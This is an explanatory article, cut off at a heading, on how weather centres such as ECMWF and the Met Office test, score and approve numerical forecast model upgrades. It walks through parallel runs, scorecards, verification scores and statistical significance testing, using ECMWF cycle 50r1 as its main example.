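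ECMWF told all users to test the new data. Those with direct access to the test system could adjust their orders there, then switch a setting to "Ready to Migrate". ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026) of the launch date warned that the changes could critically affect users' processing chains. The order forms closed on 30 April so that nothing would change in the last days before the launch. Users could not veto the launch, and if someone never switched the setting, ECMWF kept the old order and made only the unavoidable changes.

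### The Met Office's numbered suites

The Met Office groups its changes into numbered parallel suites, such as Parallel Suite 47 (PS47). Users can tell from the number which set of changes they are getting across the global, UK and ocean models, which feed one another.

Suites normally arrive about twice a year. The Met Office's *Joint WMO Technical Progress Report* for 2015 lists two between April 2015 and March 2016, each after a parallel run of one month. The first, in August 2015, moved the models to a new supercomputer, and the second followed in March 2016. According to a Met Office account of the switch to its latest supercomputer, which is in Microsoft's cloud, the new machine also ran in parallel for more than a month before it took over. PS47 was the first major science upgrade on that machine. Separating machine switches from science upgrades makes faults easier to trace, because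 new science can't be the cause if forecasts change on the day of a switch.

The Met Office noted that PS47 was also its first major science upgrade in over three years. It brought a new treatment of cloud and rain to the UK models, added wind and temperature data from more aircraft, and extended the global ensemble from 7 to 10 days. According to its *Changes & Updates* page, the Met Office scheduled the switch for 21 January 2026. Such a large package saves users from adapting several times, but it makes it harder to tell which change caused a new fault. ECMWF has the same difficulty with its hundred merged changes.

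At the Met Office, too, separate groups build and run the models. Its *Research to operations* page describes a team that links the scientists who develop the models, the technology staff who run them, and the forecasters. The team coordinates each upgrade and asks forecasters about the upgrade's wider effects.

The Met Office publishes less than the other two centres about its approvals. Its release notes describe what a suite changes and how the scores moved, but not which person or body approves it. The notes also include expected delays. With PS43, the global forecast was expected to finish about 4 minutes later than before and the global ensemble about 15 minutes later. Under the US rule, only the ensemble of the two would have needed the director's approval.

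### Why the candidate runs on both past and live weather

All three centres run their candidates live, but a 30-day test in April includes no midwinter cold and probably no Atlantic hurricane. ECMWF's standard research tests cover three months of summer and three of winter, and covering both seasons live would take most of a year. During the beta phase of 50r1, the candidate first ran on past dates until it caught up to the present, then continued in real time.

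Testing forecasts of rare events takes even more past data. The usual parallel run contains too few tropical cyclones to show whether a candidate forecasts them better. ECMWF therefore also uses *reforecasts*, in which the candidate starts from the recorded state of the atmosphere on dates over the past twenty years or so. ECMWF can't produce some of its products without them. The Extreme Forecast Index, for example, shows how unusual a forecast is for the place and time of year, so staff first have to know what the new model normally predicts there at that time.

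Reruns also let developers return to a known failure. In cycle 49r1, the ensemble sometimes started from unrealistic tropical cyclones. Chevallier and colleagues use Cyclone Freddy, from February 2023, to show how 50r1 handles this problem. Waiting for a similar storm to occur live might have taken years.

Reruns, however, lack the delays and gaps of live data. Testers can remove a file to see what happens, as Central Operations does, but they can only simulate the failures they think of. A live feed can fail in other ways, such as when a satellite file arrives half complete or a supplier changes a format overnight.

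Reruns can't show whether forecasts will arrive on time either, because they have no deadline. ECMWF's full-resolution research tests use fewer computing resources than the operational forecasts, partly because staff let them run more slowly. In operation, the same model has to share processors with other jobs that must finish on time. At the daily peak in 2018, ECMWF's forecasts used about 85% of the usable machines in one of its two clusters.

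Users' software is the third thing that needs a live run. With 50r1, ECMWF moved the ensemble's *control forecast*, the one that starts from the best initial state, into a separate file from the other fifty forecasts. A program that looked for it in the old place would not find it, however good the forecast was. In *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026), ECMWF told users that the test data was available in near real time, but that they must not use it in operations or publish it on social media. These restrictions made the run a shadow deployment, although many people could see its output.

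ECMWF sent the test files between its operational deliveries to protect the network, and they could arrive up to two days late. Users could check that their programs read the new files, but not that their own forecasts would be ready by six in the morning.

The balance between testing on past and live weather depends on the size of the change. A few cases may be enough to test a repaired wind direction. The Met Office is now completely redesigning its modelling systems, and it plans to evaluate the new systems over four years as well as run parallel suites.

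| | US (NCEP) | ECMWF | Met Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops and who runs the model | EMC and other developers; Central Operations | Research Department; Forecast Department | Model scientists; technology teams, with a team working between them |
| Past weather | Full seasons if possible, otherwise requested cases | A summer and a winter, plus reforecasts | Summer and winter results in the release notes |
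| Final live run | 30 days in a row without a problem | One month, or three for a major upgrade | One month in 2015–16 |
| Repairs during that run | Allowed, but the 30 days restart | None that alter the results | Not described in the release notes |
| Later delivery | Director must approve more than five minutes | Working group checks for delays before accepting changes | PS43 added about 4 and 15 minutes |
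| Final approval | NCEP director, on the science and then on readiness | Directorate, on the working group's advice | Not named in the release notes |

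## What a forecast scorecard measures

Weather centres summarise the comparison between two models in a scorecard, a table of small coloured cells, because a year of forecasts from both is too much to read through. Each cell shows whether the candidate did better or worse than the incumbent on one variable, in one region, at one lead time and by one score. ECMWF's online scorecard for the 50r1 ensemble has 46 rows, such as temperature at a given height, for ten regions and five scores, giving up to 2,300 combinations, each with a series of lead times.

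### How two sets of forecasts become one cell

Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, sets out the calculation. Both models forecast the same variable on the same dates. For each date, the evaluators work out each model's error over the region and subtract the incumbent's error from the candidate's. They then average these differences over all the dates and divide by the incumbent's average error:

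cell value = average of (candidate's error − incumbent's error) ÷ average of incumbent's error

Suppose the variable is the temperature two metres above the ground, three days ahead, and the region has only two grid points, which count equally. On the first date, the incumbent is 0.4 °C too warm at one point and 2.8 °C too cold at the other. The squares of these errors are 0.16 and 7.84. Their mean is 4, and the square root of that is 2.0 °C. The candidate's errors are 0.7 °C and 2.3 °C, which give 1.7 °C. With three more dates, the results might look like this:

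| Date | Incumbent's error (°C) | Candidate's error (°C) | Difference (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The cell value is −0.1 ÷ 2.0, or −5%, so the candidate's error is 5% smaller.

On ECMWF's scorecards, blue means the candidate is better, red means it is worse, and a stronger colour means a larger difference. The colouring also depends on how confident evaluators can be that the difference is not due to chance, and four dates are far too few for much confidence. An ordinary statistical test would put the 5% gain above the 50% confidence level but below the 95% level. Readers of the online scorecard can choose how strict the colouring is, and this cell would be pale blue at the middle setting and grey at the strictest. ECMWF's May 2026 *Scorecard* for its machine-learned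 model uses the strictest setting, which greys out cells below 95% confidence, and frames those that reach 99.7%.

Comparing models on the same dates matters because errors vary far more with the weather than between the models. Geer looked at five-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa level in the northern hemisphere. The typical error was as low as 20 metres in some summer periods and reached 65 metres in winter, while the difference between two nearly identical systems on the same date was usually under 2 metres. Geer also averaged the errors date by date, because pooling the squared errors from the whole year would make the large winter errors dominate the result.

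NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, publishes similar scorecards with the sign reversed. It computes 100 × (incumbent's error − candidate's error) ÷ incumbent's error, so a positive number is an improvement, and it prints the number in the cell.

### The four main scores

The error in the example is the *root mean square error* (RMSE). ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* gives the general formula, where f is the forecast, v is the value that verifies it and w is the weight of each point:

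RMSE = √( Σ w(f − v)² ÷ Σ w )

Because the errors are squared, one error of 4 °C adds as much as four errors of 2 °C. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a regular grid has too many points there. Evaluators correct for this by weighting each point by the cosine of its latitude, so a point at 60° north counts half as much as one on the equator.

The anomaly correlation, already the main score in the US tests of 1985, compares patterns. Evaluators subtract the normal value for the place and season, c, from both the forecast and the verifying value. They then subtract the regional average of each set of departures, M_f and M_v, and correlate what remains:

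ACC = Σ w(f − c − M_f)(v − c − M_v) ÷ √( Σ w(f − c − M_f)² × Σ w(v − c − M_v)² )

Suppose three towns turn out to be 2 °C above normal, normal and 2 °C below normal. A forecast of +4, +2 and 0 is 2 °C too warm everywhere, so its RMSE is 2 °C, but its correlation is a perfect 1. So if a new model shifts all its values by the same amount, its RMSE can get worse while its anomaly correlation stays the same. Geer found that the two scores give very similar results for the flow in the middle latitudes several days ahead. They can differ in the tropics and the stratosphere, where constant errors are a larger part of the total error.

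Ensembles need a score for a whole set of forecasts. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) starts with the average distance between the members x and the observed value y, then subtracts half the average distance between the members themselves. Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, write it for M members as:

CRPS = (1/M) Σ|x_j − y| − (1/2M²) ΣΣ|x_j − x_k|

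Lower is better, and with a single member the score is just the absolute error. Take an ensemble of two members that forecast winds of 5 and 7 m/s, and suppose the wind turns out to be 6 m/s. The average distance to the observation is 1. The average distance between members, counting each member's distance of zero from itself, is also 1. The score is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A wider ensemble does worse on that day but better if the wind is strong:

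| Observed wind | Members at 5 and 7 m/s | Members at 2 and 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 m/s | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Over many days, the best average score goes to an ensemble whose spread matches the real uncertainty, so a modeller can't gain by simply making the ensemble wider. The same score can also be written as an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here F(z) is the share of members at or below a threshold z, and 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if the observed value was at or below that threshold and 0 if not. The score adds up the squared gaps between the two over every possible threshold, so evaluators can also split it by threshold to see how a model did on light and heavy rain separately. As Ruparell and colleagues point out, evaluators can't tell from the total alone what went wrong. The ensemble may have had too much spread, too little spread, a constant error or one member far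 from the rest. ECMWF's ensemble scorecard therefore has a separate column for spread. That column uses purple and green instead of red and blue, because more spread is not in itself better or worse.

Rain is harder to score, because most days in most places are dry and a few downpours account for much of the error. For single forecasts, ECMWF uses SEEPS, the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space, which sorts each day into dry, light rain or heavy rain. ECMWF counts a day as dry if it has at most 0.2 mm of rain, and sets the boundary between light and heavy according to the local climate, so that light rain is twice as common as heavy. A town with 90 wet days a year would have 60 light ones and 30 heavy ones, whether in Norway or Spain. The penalty for choosing the wrong category depends on how common each category is there. "Equitable" means that a forecaster who guesses at random,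 or always forecasts "dry", can expect the same poor score. SEEPS does not distinguish between amounts within a category, so forecasts of 15 mm and 80 mm may both count as heavy.

### Analyses and observations as the truth

Each of these formulas compares the forecast with a reference value. Evaluators can take that value from an analysis, which covers the whole globe evenly and is easy to handle, or from observations. ECMWF's scorecards have one block of rows for each.

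The trouble with an analysis, as NCEP found in 1998, is that it can share the model's errors. Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020), in *"Twin-analysis" verification*, work at the Japan Meteorological Agency and set out the algebra. If f is the forecast, a the analysis and t the unknown truth, then averaged over many cases (E):

E(f − a)² = E(f − t)² + E(a − t)² − 2 Cov(f − t, a − t)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the forecast and the analysis tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the forecast has a true error of 2 °C and the analysis has one of 1 °C. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the measured error is √(4 + 1), or 2.2 °C. If their correlation is 0.75, the measured error falls to √(4 + 1 − 3), or 1.4 °C, even though the forecast is just as wrong. In the extreme case, a centre that used no observations would have an analysis identical to its forecast,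 so its measured error would be zero.

To measure the effect, Hotta and colleagues ran two copies of the agency's system with the same model and observations but independent first guesses. They then scored the first copy's forecasts against each copy's analysis. Forecasts up to about two days ahead scored significantly worse against the second copy's analysis. For temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) and humidity at 700 hPa, the difference lasted three days or more. For the 500 hPa height one day ahead, the difference was about as large as the effect of adding or removing one AMSU-A, a satellite instrument that measures temperature. Centres use scorecards to judge changes of about that size. The test still underestimates the problem, because both copies used the same model and shared its constant errors.

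The effect can also count against a good candidate. When a centre adds observations in a region that had few, its analyses move further from the model's own forecasts. Scores against those analyses can then get worse even though the forecasts fit the observations better. Cycle 50r1 uses more temperature readings from near the ground and denser satellite data, so its analysis scores for the first day or so need particular care. Hotta and colleagues suggest ignoring apparent losses at that range, though they acknowledge this may be controversial.

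Evaluators also have to choose which analysis to score forecasts against. Using the incumbent's analysis for both models gives the incumbent an advantage at short lead times, while using each model's own analysis means the two are scored against different references. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* describes a scorecard that takes the second approach, scoring each version of the machine-learned model against the analysis it started from. The choice matters less at longer lead times. When Geer repeated his whole study with ECMWF's operational analyses as the reference, the scores changed noticeably only in the first two days.

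Observations avoid most of this, because a thermometer's errors are unrelated to the model's. But ECMWF's definitions give every observation equal weight, so regions with many weather stations, such as Europe, count for more than regions with few, such as the southern oceans. A station also measures one spot, while the model forecasts an average over a box several kilometres wide. Evaluators can easily correct some of that mismatch. If a station lies 200 metres below the average height of its grid box, they add 1.3 °C to the forecast before scoring it. Differences in wind and rain within a box are much harder to remove, and they mattered for cycle 50r1.

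### Reading the scorecards for cycle 50r1

ECMWF published two scorecards for the new cycle, one for the control forecast and one for the ensemble. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) reports that the control scorecard covers over 420 forecasts started between 1 May 2024 and 14 July 2025. Two starts a day would have produced 880 in that period. The ensemble takes much more computing to run, and its scorecard covers more than 117 forecasts, from under a third of the days between 1 June 2024 and 21 June 2025.

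Both scorecards are mostly blue. The largest gain, up to 15%, is in forecasts of the quasi-biennial oscillation, a band of wind high above the equator that switches between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months. Forecasts of temperature and wind at two levels of the tropical atmosphere improved by up to 7%. Forecasts of cloud cover, dew point and wind over the sea improved by only 1 to 2%, but these variables are closer to what most people use a forecast for.

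ECMWF listed the losses too, and in 2026 Chevallier and colleagues presented them again in a webinar for users, with some different figures:

| Forecast that got worse | Autumn 2025 article | 2026 webinar | ECMWF's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 50 hPa level, about 20 km up | Up to 15% | 0.5–1% | Average values shifted |
| Temperature near the ground in the tropics | 1–2% | 1–5% | Slightly too cold over land |
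| Relative humidity at 250 hPa | About 2% | Worse, no figure | Changes to convection |
| Ensemble CRPS for rain and 10-metre wind | Up to 3% | 1–3% | Partly the reduced spread |
| Average wave period (RMSE) | Not listed | Worse, no figure | The model now forecasts waves in sea ice |

The reported loss at 50 hPa shrank from as much as 15% in the article to 1% or less in the webinar. This may be partly because the article gives the worst case and the webinar a typical one. The samples may also differ. The webinar slides don't date their scorecards, but their tropical cyclone results run to January 2026, half a year past the end of the article's sample. The candidate had been running in the beta phase during that time.

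The mix of regions and lead times could also account for a gap that large. ECMWF attributes the loss mainly to a shift in average values, caused by new assumptions about dust and other particles in the air. A shift of 5.7 metres, for example, would raise the error from √(10²) to √(10² + 5.7²), or 11.5 metres, where the incumbent's typical error is 10 metres, which is 15% worse. It would raise a typical error of 40 metres to only 40.4 metres, which is 1% worse. A constant shift therefore produces the largest percentage losses in the tropics, where the height of a pressure level varies little, and in the first days of a forecast, when errors are small everywhere. The anomaly correlation is unaffected by such a shift, and it improved by 1% at the same level in the webinar's results.

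The same particle assumptions also helped improve temperature forecasts in the tropical atmosphere, so ECMWF couldn't have removed the change that caused the loss without giving up some of that improvement.

The loss on waves is different because it comes from a more realistic treatment of sea ice. The old model blocked waves completely where ice covered more than 30% of the water, while the new one lets them in and weakens them gradually. The new model therefore makes forecasts, and errors, in places where the old one forecast no waves. The pattern of wave periods improved even though the RMSE got worse.

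### A repair that made a score worse

The ensemble in Cycle 49r1, the incumbent, was known to produce forecasts of wind ten metres above the ground that were too spread out, with some members showing extreme winds that had no basis. The fault came from the random changes that the ensemble makes to the model's physics to represent uncertainty. For 50r1, the modellers drew the changes that affect surface friction from a narrower range. The spread of the wind forecasts fell by 15%, as intended, and the ensemble average became 1 to 2% more accurate, but the CRPS for wind got worse.

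The mismatch between a grid box and a single station explains most of this. A forecast for the average wind over a box should have less spread than the readings of individual stations inside it, where trees, hills and buildings add variation. An ensemble with too much spread covers some of that variation by accident and scores better as a result.

A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose the true uncertainty in the box average has a standard deviation of 3 m/s, and stations within the box scatter around that average by another 2 m/s. One ensemble has the correct spread of 3 m/s, another has 3.5 m/s, and both are normally distributed. If evaluators score them against the stations, the correct ensemble's CRPS is about 0.7% worse than the other's. If the evaluators first add random scatter of 2 m/s to every member of both ensembles, so that the forecasts also describe single stations, the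 correct ensemble's CRPS is about 0.3% better.

ECMWF made a correction of this kind for 50r1. Polichtchouk and colleagues report that it made the two cycles' wind scores nearly equal and halved the apparent loss for rain. They attribute the rest of the loss to the new model producing about 1% more rain, with a shift towards light amounts. The new model does better for moderate to heavy rain, starting at about 10 mm a day. RMSE and SEEPS both improved for the same rain forecasts, while the CRPS got worse.

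Correcting a score after an unwelcome result is obviously risky, but ECMWF has a reasonable defence because it published the method in 2020, long before this upgrade. The correction removed only most of the loss in the wind score and didn't show that the new winds were better. The argument for the change still depends on the false extremes in the old winds. The corrected comparison was also small, with 77 forecasts for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Of these, 66 were from June to early August and 11 from December, so the comparison included little of the season when strong winds are most common there.

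### One number instead of a table

A centre can also combine its scores into a single index. The Met Office's numerical weather prediction (NWP) index, for example, is a weighted combination of scores for different variables and lead times. ECMWF's main headline score for its control forecast is simpler. It is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics falls to 80%. ECMWF plots this score monthly to track progress over the years.

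An index works well for that purpose. It also helps at the gate, because if the centre fixes the weights before the tests, nobody can decide afterwards that only the blue cells matter. A scorecard leaves people free to do that. Counting its cells can also mislead them, because neighbouring levels and lead times tend to improve or get worse together.

An index's result depends on its weights. At the upper end of the ranges in the 2025 article, the candidate gains 7% in tropical winds aloft and loses 2% in tropical temperatures near the ground. With 30% of the weight on the winds and 70% on the temperatures, it gains 0.7% overall. With 20% and 80%, it loses 0.2%. A forecaster in the tropics couldn't learn from either total that the new model is too cold over land. The right weights also differ between users. An index for a county's road crews would put nearly all its weight on temperatures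 near the ground on winter nights, and none on the wind 20 km above the equator.

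## Telling a real improvement from chance

If a weather centre runs two equally good models for a few months, one of them will come out slightly ahead by luck. A statistical test gives the probability that luck alone would produce a lead at least as large as the one observed.

### Both models face the same days

The test uses the same date-by-date differences in error as a scorecard cell. These *paired differences* make the test far more sensitive, because subtracting one error from the other removes most of the effect of each day's weather.

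The gain depends on how closely the two models' errors, A and B, rise and fall together:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose each model's error varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.98. The daily differences between the errors then have a standard deviation of √(100 + 100 − 196), or 2 metres. If the centre had tested the models on unrelated days, the covariance would be zero and the standard deviation would be √200, or about 14 metres. The centre would then need 50 times as many forecasts for the same precision.

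The test divides the mean difference d̄ by its *standard error*, the typical size of a chance fluctuation in that mean:

t = d̄ ÷ (s / √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of forecasts. With a few hundred forecasts, a t beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 95% level, meaning luck alone would produce a value that large only 5% of the time. The four dates used earlier to illustrate a scorecard cell have a mean difference of −0.1 °C and a standard deviation of 0.18 °C, so t is −1.1, which is within the ±3.2 threshold for four dates.

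### Days that resemble one another

The formula treats every difference as a fresh piece of evidence. But if the candidate handles a certain weather pattern well and the pattern lasts a week, its seven good results are partly one result repeated. A simple correction replaces n with an *effective sample size*:

n_eff = n(1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between one paired difference and the next. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a study of machine-learned forecasting, applies this correction at every point on its maps.

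Suppose a candidate's errors are 0.5% smaller on average over 420 forecasts, about as many as in the control scorecard for cycle 50r1. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 5%, and r is 0.3.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 420 | 226 |
| Standard error | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| t | 2.05 | 1.50 |
| Significant at 95%? | Yes | No |

With the correction, a gain of 0.5% would need about 710 forecasts to pass, or nearly a year at two a day.

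The correction can be much larger than this. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a machine-learned weather model and compared it with ECMWF's on 730 forecasts from 2018. The effective sample size ranged from 16 to 501, depending on the variable and lead time, and was generally smallest for short forecasts of conditions high in the atmosphere.

### An upgrade that changed nothing

In a 2016 study in *Tellus A*, Geer checked whether the test itself was reliable. He ran three versions of ECMWF's system on the weather from January 2011 to July 2013, producing 1,885 forecasts with each. One was the control, and another lacked one of the seven AMSU-A satellite instruments. The third was scientifically identical to the control, differing only in tiny rounding errors. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, these errors grow until the forecasts visibly differ, but neither version is better. Any significant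 difference between the third version and the control is therefore a false alarm.

The ordinary t-test raised too many false alarms. For forecasts 12 hours apart, Geer found that the confidence range had to be 22% wider, which is equivalent to discarding a third of the sample. The correlation between successive differences was 0.15, for which the simple formula for n_eff discards only a quarter of the sample. The formula discards too little because it assumes that the correlation falls to 0.15², or about 0.02, one step later, whereas Geer measured 0.07. Estimating the correction from the test sample is also unreliable, because with 360 forecasts the estimated widening could easily be anywhere between 12% and 31%. Geer therefore recommended a fixed value taken from a much longer experiment.

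Removing the satellite instrument raised the error of five-day forecasts for the 500 hPa height by 0.18 metres, or about 0.5%. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 1.76 metres, ten times as much. Yet 0.5% is a worthwhile effect for a single change, since all of ECMWF's changes together improve its scores by about 2% a year. Geer calculated how many forecasts it takes for a change of a given size to reach significance:

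| Change in five-day error | Forecasts needed | Days, at two forecasts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 | 14 |
| 1% | 108 | 54 |
| 0.5% | 424 | 212 |
| 0.25% | 1,690 | 845 |

Even these numbers are too low for planning a test, because they are the points at which an *observed* change just reaches 95% confidence. If the true gain is 0.5%, the observed gain will fall short of that about half the time, so 424 forecasts give only an even chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 870 forecasts.

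Spacing the forecasts further apart makes them less alike, but it doesn't save time. With one forecast every two days, detecting Geer's 0.5% change requires only 286 forecasts, but these take 572 days instead of 212. He concluded that ECMWF's six-month tests were probably too short. Detecting a change of 0.2% would require about 3,000 forecasts, or four years, so a centre could make its forecasts slightly worse several times without noticing.

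Later work has mostly supported the corrected test. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes it as standard for data-driven forecasts and equivalent to the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use. *Testing the tests* (Gilleland, Hering and colleagues, 2018) compared common methods on simulated forecasts that were correlated both in time and with each other. A variant called the Hering–Genton test performed best. Methods that resample the data in blocks of consecutive days also did well, but they needed large samples.

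### Hundreds of cells, few independent results

A scorecard repeats the test in every cell. Suppose a centre used ECMWF's three confidence levels to make a 1,000-cell scorecard comparing Geer's control with its identical twin. Even with a perfectly calibrated test, the centre should expect about 500 cells to pass at the 50% level, 50 at the 95% level and 3 at the 99.7% level. Roughly half of the coloured cells would be blue.

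Those are averages, and a single scorecard could look very different because its cells are correlated. If the candidate happens to forecast a few storms well, its forecasts of pressure, wind and temperature all improve, at several heights and for several days ahead, so twenty blue cells may reflect one piece of luck. Geer estimated that the usual large-scale scores outside the tropics amount to only about four independent tests, one for each hemisphere at medium range (days 3 to 6) and one for each at long range (days 7 to 10). Scores for rain, the tropics and the stratosphere add some more, but far fewer than one per cell.

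The chance of at least one false positive in N independent tests at the 95% level is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 19% for four tests on one candidate and 46% for twelve tests across three candidates. A team that tries three versions of a change and keeps the one with a significant gain may therefore have picked it almost at random. When ECMWF staff had to repeat a set of 360-forecast experiments because of a compiler fault, a significant effect at day seven moved from the northern hemisphere to the southern.

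One remedy is the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level required of each test. To keep the overall risk of a false result at 5%, each of N independent tests must reach a confidence level of 0.95^(1/N), which is 98.7% for four tests and 99.6% for twelve. ECMWF's strictest level, 99.7%, is enough for about 17 independent tests.

Correcting for hundreds of cells in this way would hide many real changes. Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, recommends limiting the *false discovery rate*, the share of significant results that are false. Evaluators sort the cells from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance. They find the last cell whose p-value is at most 5% × (its rank ÷ the number of cells), and accept that cell and all those before it. If the hundredth of 1,000 cells has a p-value of 0.005,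 the first hundred pass, and at most about five of them should be false. Wilks warns that without such a limit, false results on a map cluster into what look like real weather patterns, and researchers then invent explanations for them.

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, instead draw a confidence band wide enough to cover all the scores at once. They compared temperature forecasts for Europe at 31 lead times from ECMWF's ensemble and from a machine-learned model to which they had added uncertainty estimates. The machine-learned forecasts were significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead, while ECMWF's were more accurate beyond 150 hours. Unlike a coloured cell, a band also shows how large the gain might plausibly be.

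All of these corrections work only if every test is counted. If developers search the results for a region where the candidate did well and report only that region, the correction has to cover every region they looked at. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a protocol for testing forecasts for farmers, rules out headline claims based on the best subset chosen after seeing the results.

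### Better, no worse, or acceptable in severe weather

A centre may adopt a candidate for reasons other than accuracy, as ECMWF's rules allow. It then needs to know that the candidate isn't appreciably worse. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this, because a test on twenty forecasts will seldom find one even if the candidate is 1% worse.

Drug regulators have a stricter test. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) defines a new treatment as superior if the whole 95% confidence interval for its advantage lies above zero. The treatment is *non-inferior* if the whole interval lies above −Δ, where Δ is a margin set in advance. In the example with 420 forecasts, the corrected interval runs from a loss of about 0.2% to a gain of about 1.2%. The candidate therefore does not qualify as superior, but with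 a margin of 0.5% it is non-inferior.

The margin should reflect how much loss users can accept. The agency calls it bad practice to choose a margin simply because a trial of feasible size can meet it. It also warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Testing weather models only in settled weather has this fault, because both models do well, the differences between them are small, and the candidate passes without being tested on storms.

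Repeated non-inferiority tests can let quality drift downwards. If ten upgrades in a row each lose 0.4% and each passes with a margin of 0.5%, the last model is about 4% worse than the first. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for a diagnostic program with two scores: the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update made one score 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the scores swapped roles with each update, so both lost 1.25 points every two updates. When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, both scores ended significantly below where they began. Comparing each update with every version approved so far limited the decline. But in another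 simulation, where updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better, comparing only with the latest approved version gave the best average performance.

Rare severe events need their own test, because a candidate can pass on its average error and still fail on them. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble. A standard statistical correction cut this to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble forecast records too often. Only about 72 occurred for every 100 its forecasts implied. Wessel and colleagues could detect this because they scored every day, as Buizza and colleagues recommend for extreme weather,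 with thresholds fixed from past climate. Even with a full year of forecasts for the world's land, they warn that single heatwaves strongly affect the results at individual places.

### What a month of live running can settle

Two forecasts a day give 60 in a month. If s is 5% and r is 0.3, as before, the effective sample size is 32 and the confidence interval extends 1.8 percentage points on either side of the observed change.

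| Question | What the month would have to show |
|---|---|
| Is the candidate better? | An observed gain of more than 1.8% |
| Is it no worse by more than 0.5%? | An observed gain of more than 1.3% |
| Is it acceptable in rare severe weather? | At least six severe events, with the candidate right and the incumbent wrong each time |

A gain of 1.8% is close to ECMWF's improvement in a year. Showing that one system is better than another takes at least six events, even if it does better on every one. If the two systems were equally good, each event would be like a coin toss. Six heads or six tails in a row come up 3% of the time, but five in a row come up 6% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. A county rarely has six severe ice storms in a month, and a harm that has never occurred needs a different calculation.

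*Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) gives an example. In July, GraphCast's five-day errors for the 500 hPa height averaged about 2.7 metres more than those of ECMWF's model. With 61 paired forecasts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

A month of live running can still reveal a large fault, such as a 5% loss, but most of the evidence on accuracy has to come from reruns of past weather or a much longer live run. The month's confidence interval accounts only for chance variation within the kind of weather sampled, so it doesn't cover other seasons.

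If evaluators test a live run at the 95% level once a week for four weeks and stop as soon as the candidate is significantly ahead, their risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 13%. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) presents a test that avoids this problem for forecasts of yes-or-no events such as rain. The test works like a bet against the claim that the candidate is no better. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, and if the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever grows to 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the stake every day and stop at any time. In the paper's case study of rain forecasts, this method led to the same conclusions as advanced conventional tests.

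## How the decision is made when results are mixed

NCEP's director and ECMWF's Directorate decide whether an upgrade goes ahead. They can approve one with red cells on its scorecard or reject one whose scorecard is mostly blue. Evaluators give them scores, forecasters' opinions and case studies of storms, and try to explain why the upgrade did worse on some measures.

### Explaining a loss

ECMWF put Cycle 50r1 into service despite several losses on its scorecards. The causes of those losses matter more than their size. The losses on wave period and ensemble wind came mostly from making the model more realistic, but the slight cold error over tropical land and the excess of light rain are real faults. The cycle also brought gains, such as showers that reach further inland.

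Evaluators need a way to test explanations for bad results, because it is easy to come up with one afterwards. For 50r1, the corrected wind comparison and the pattern score at 50 hPa both supported ECMWF's explanations. A claim that a forecast has become more useful is harder to check. ECMWF made such a claim for version 2 of its machine-learned model, launched the same day as 50r1, when it accepted slightly worse error scores in exchange for less smoothed forecasts. It also reported Arctic temperature scores up to 30% worse, a real loss in forecast quality, because the model had not fully learned how temperature behaves near snow-covered sea ice.

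Case studies help when a global score can't isolate a known fault. The old model forecast too many showers over the sea and too few inland when the wind blew onshore. Chevallier and colleagues compared both models with observed rain on particular days of the parallel run, including 1 September 2025 in Wales and 24 August in Latvia and Lithuania. The new model carried the rain further inland. Chosen days prove little, but the team also used weather radar to check forecasts for northern central Europe over that summer and autumn. The new model had smaller errors and more realistic rain patterns.

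Some losses are tolerable if users know about them, because forecasters can correct for a constant error. A warning helps much less if the error varies unpredictably. ECMWF (2026) updated its public lists of known issues on the day 50r1 launched and marked the new entries.

Users' complaints can also lead to improvements. In 2025, a user in one of ECMWF's member states reported that the forecasts had predicted far too much rain. Staff investigated this and other cases and found that the model tends to forecast too much rain when the air near the ground is dry. They changed ecPoint, ECMWF's rainfall program, to take this dryness into account.

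### Asking the forecasters

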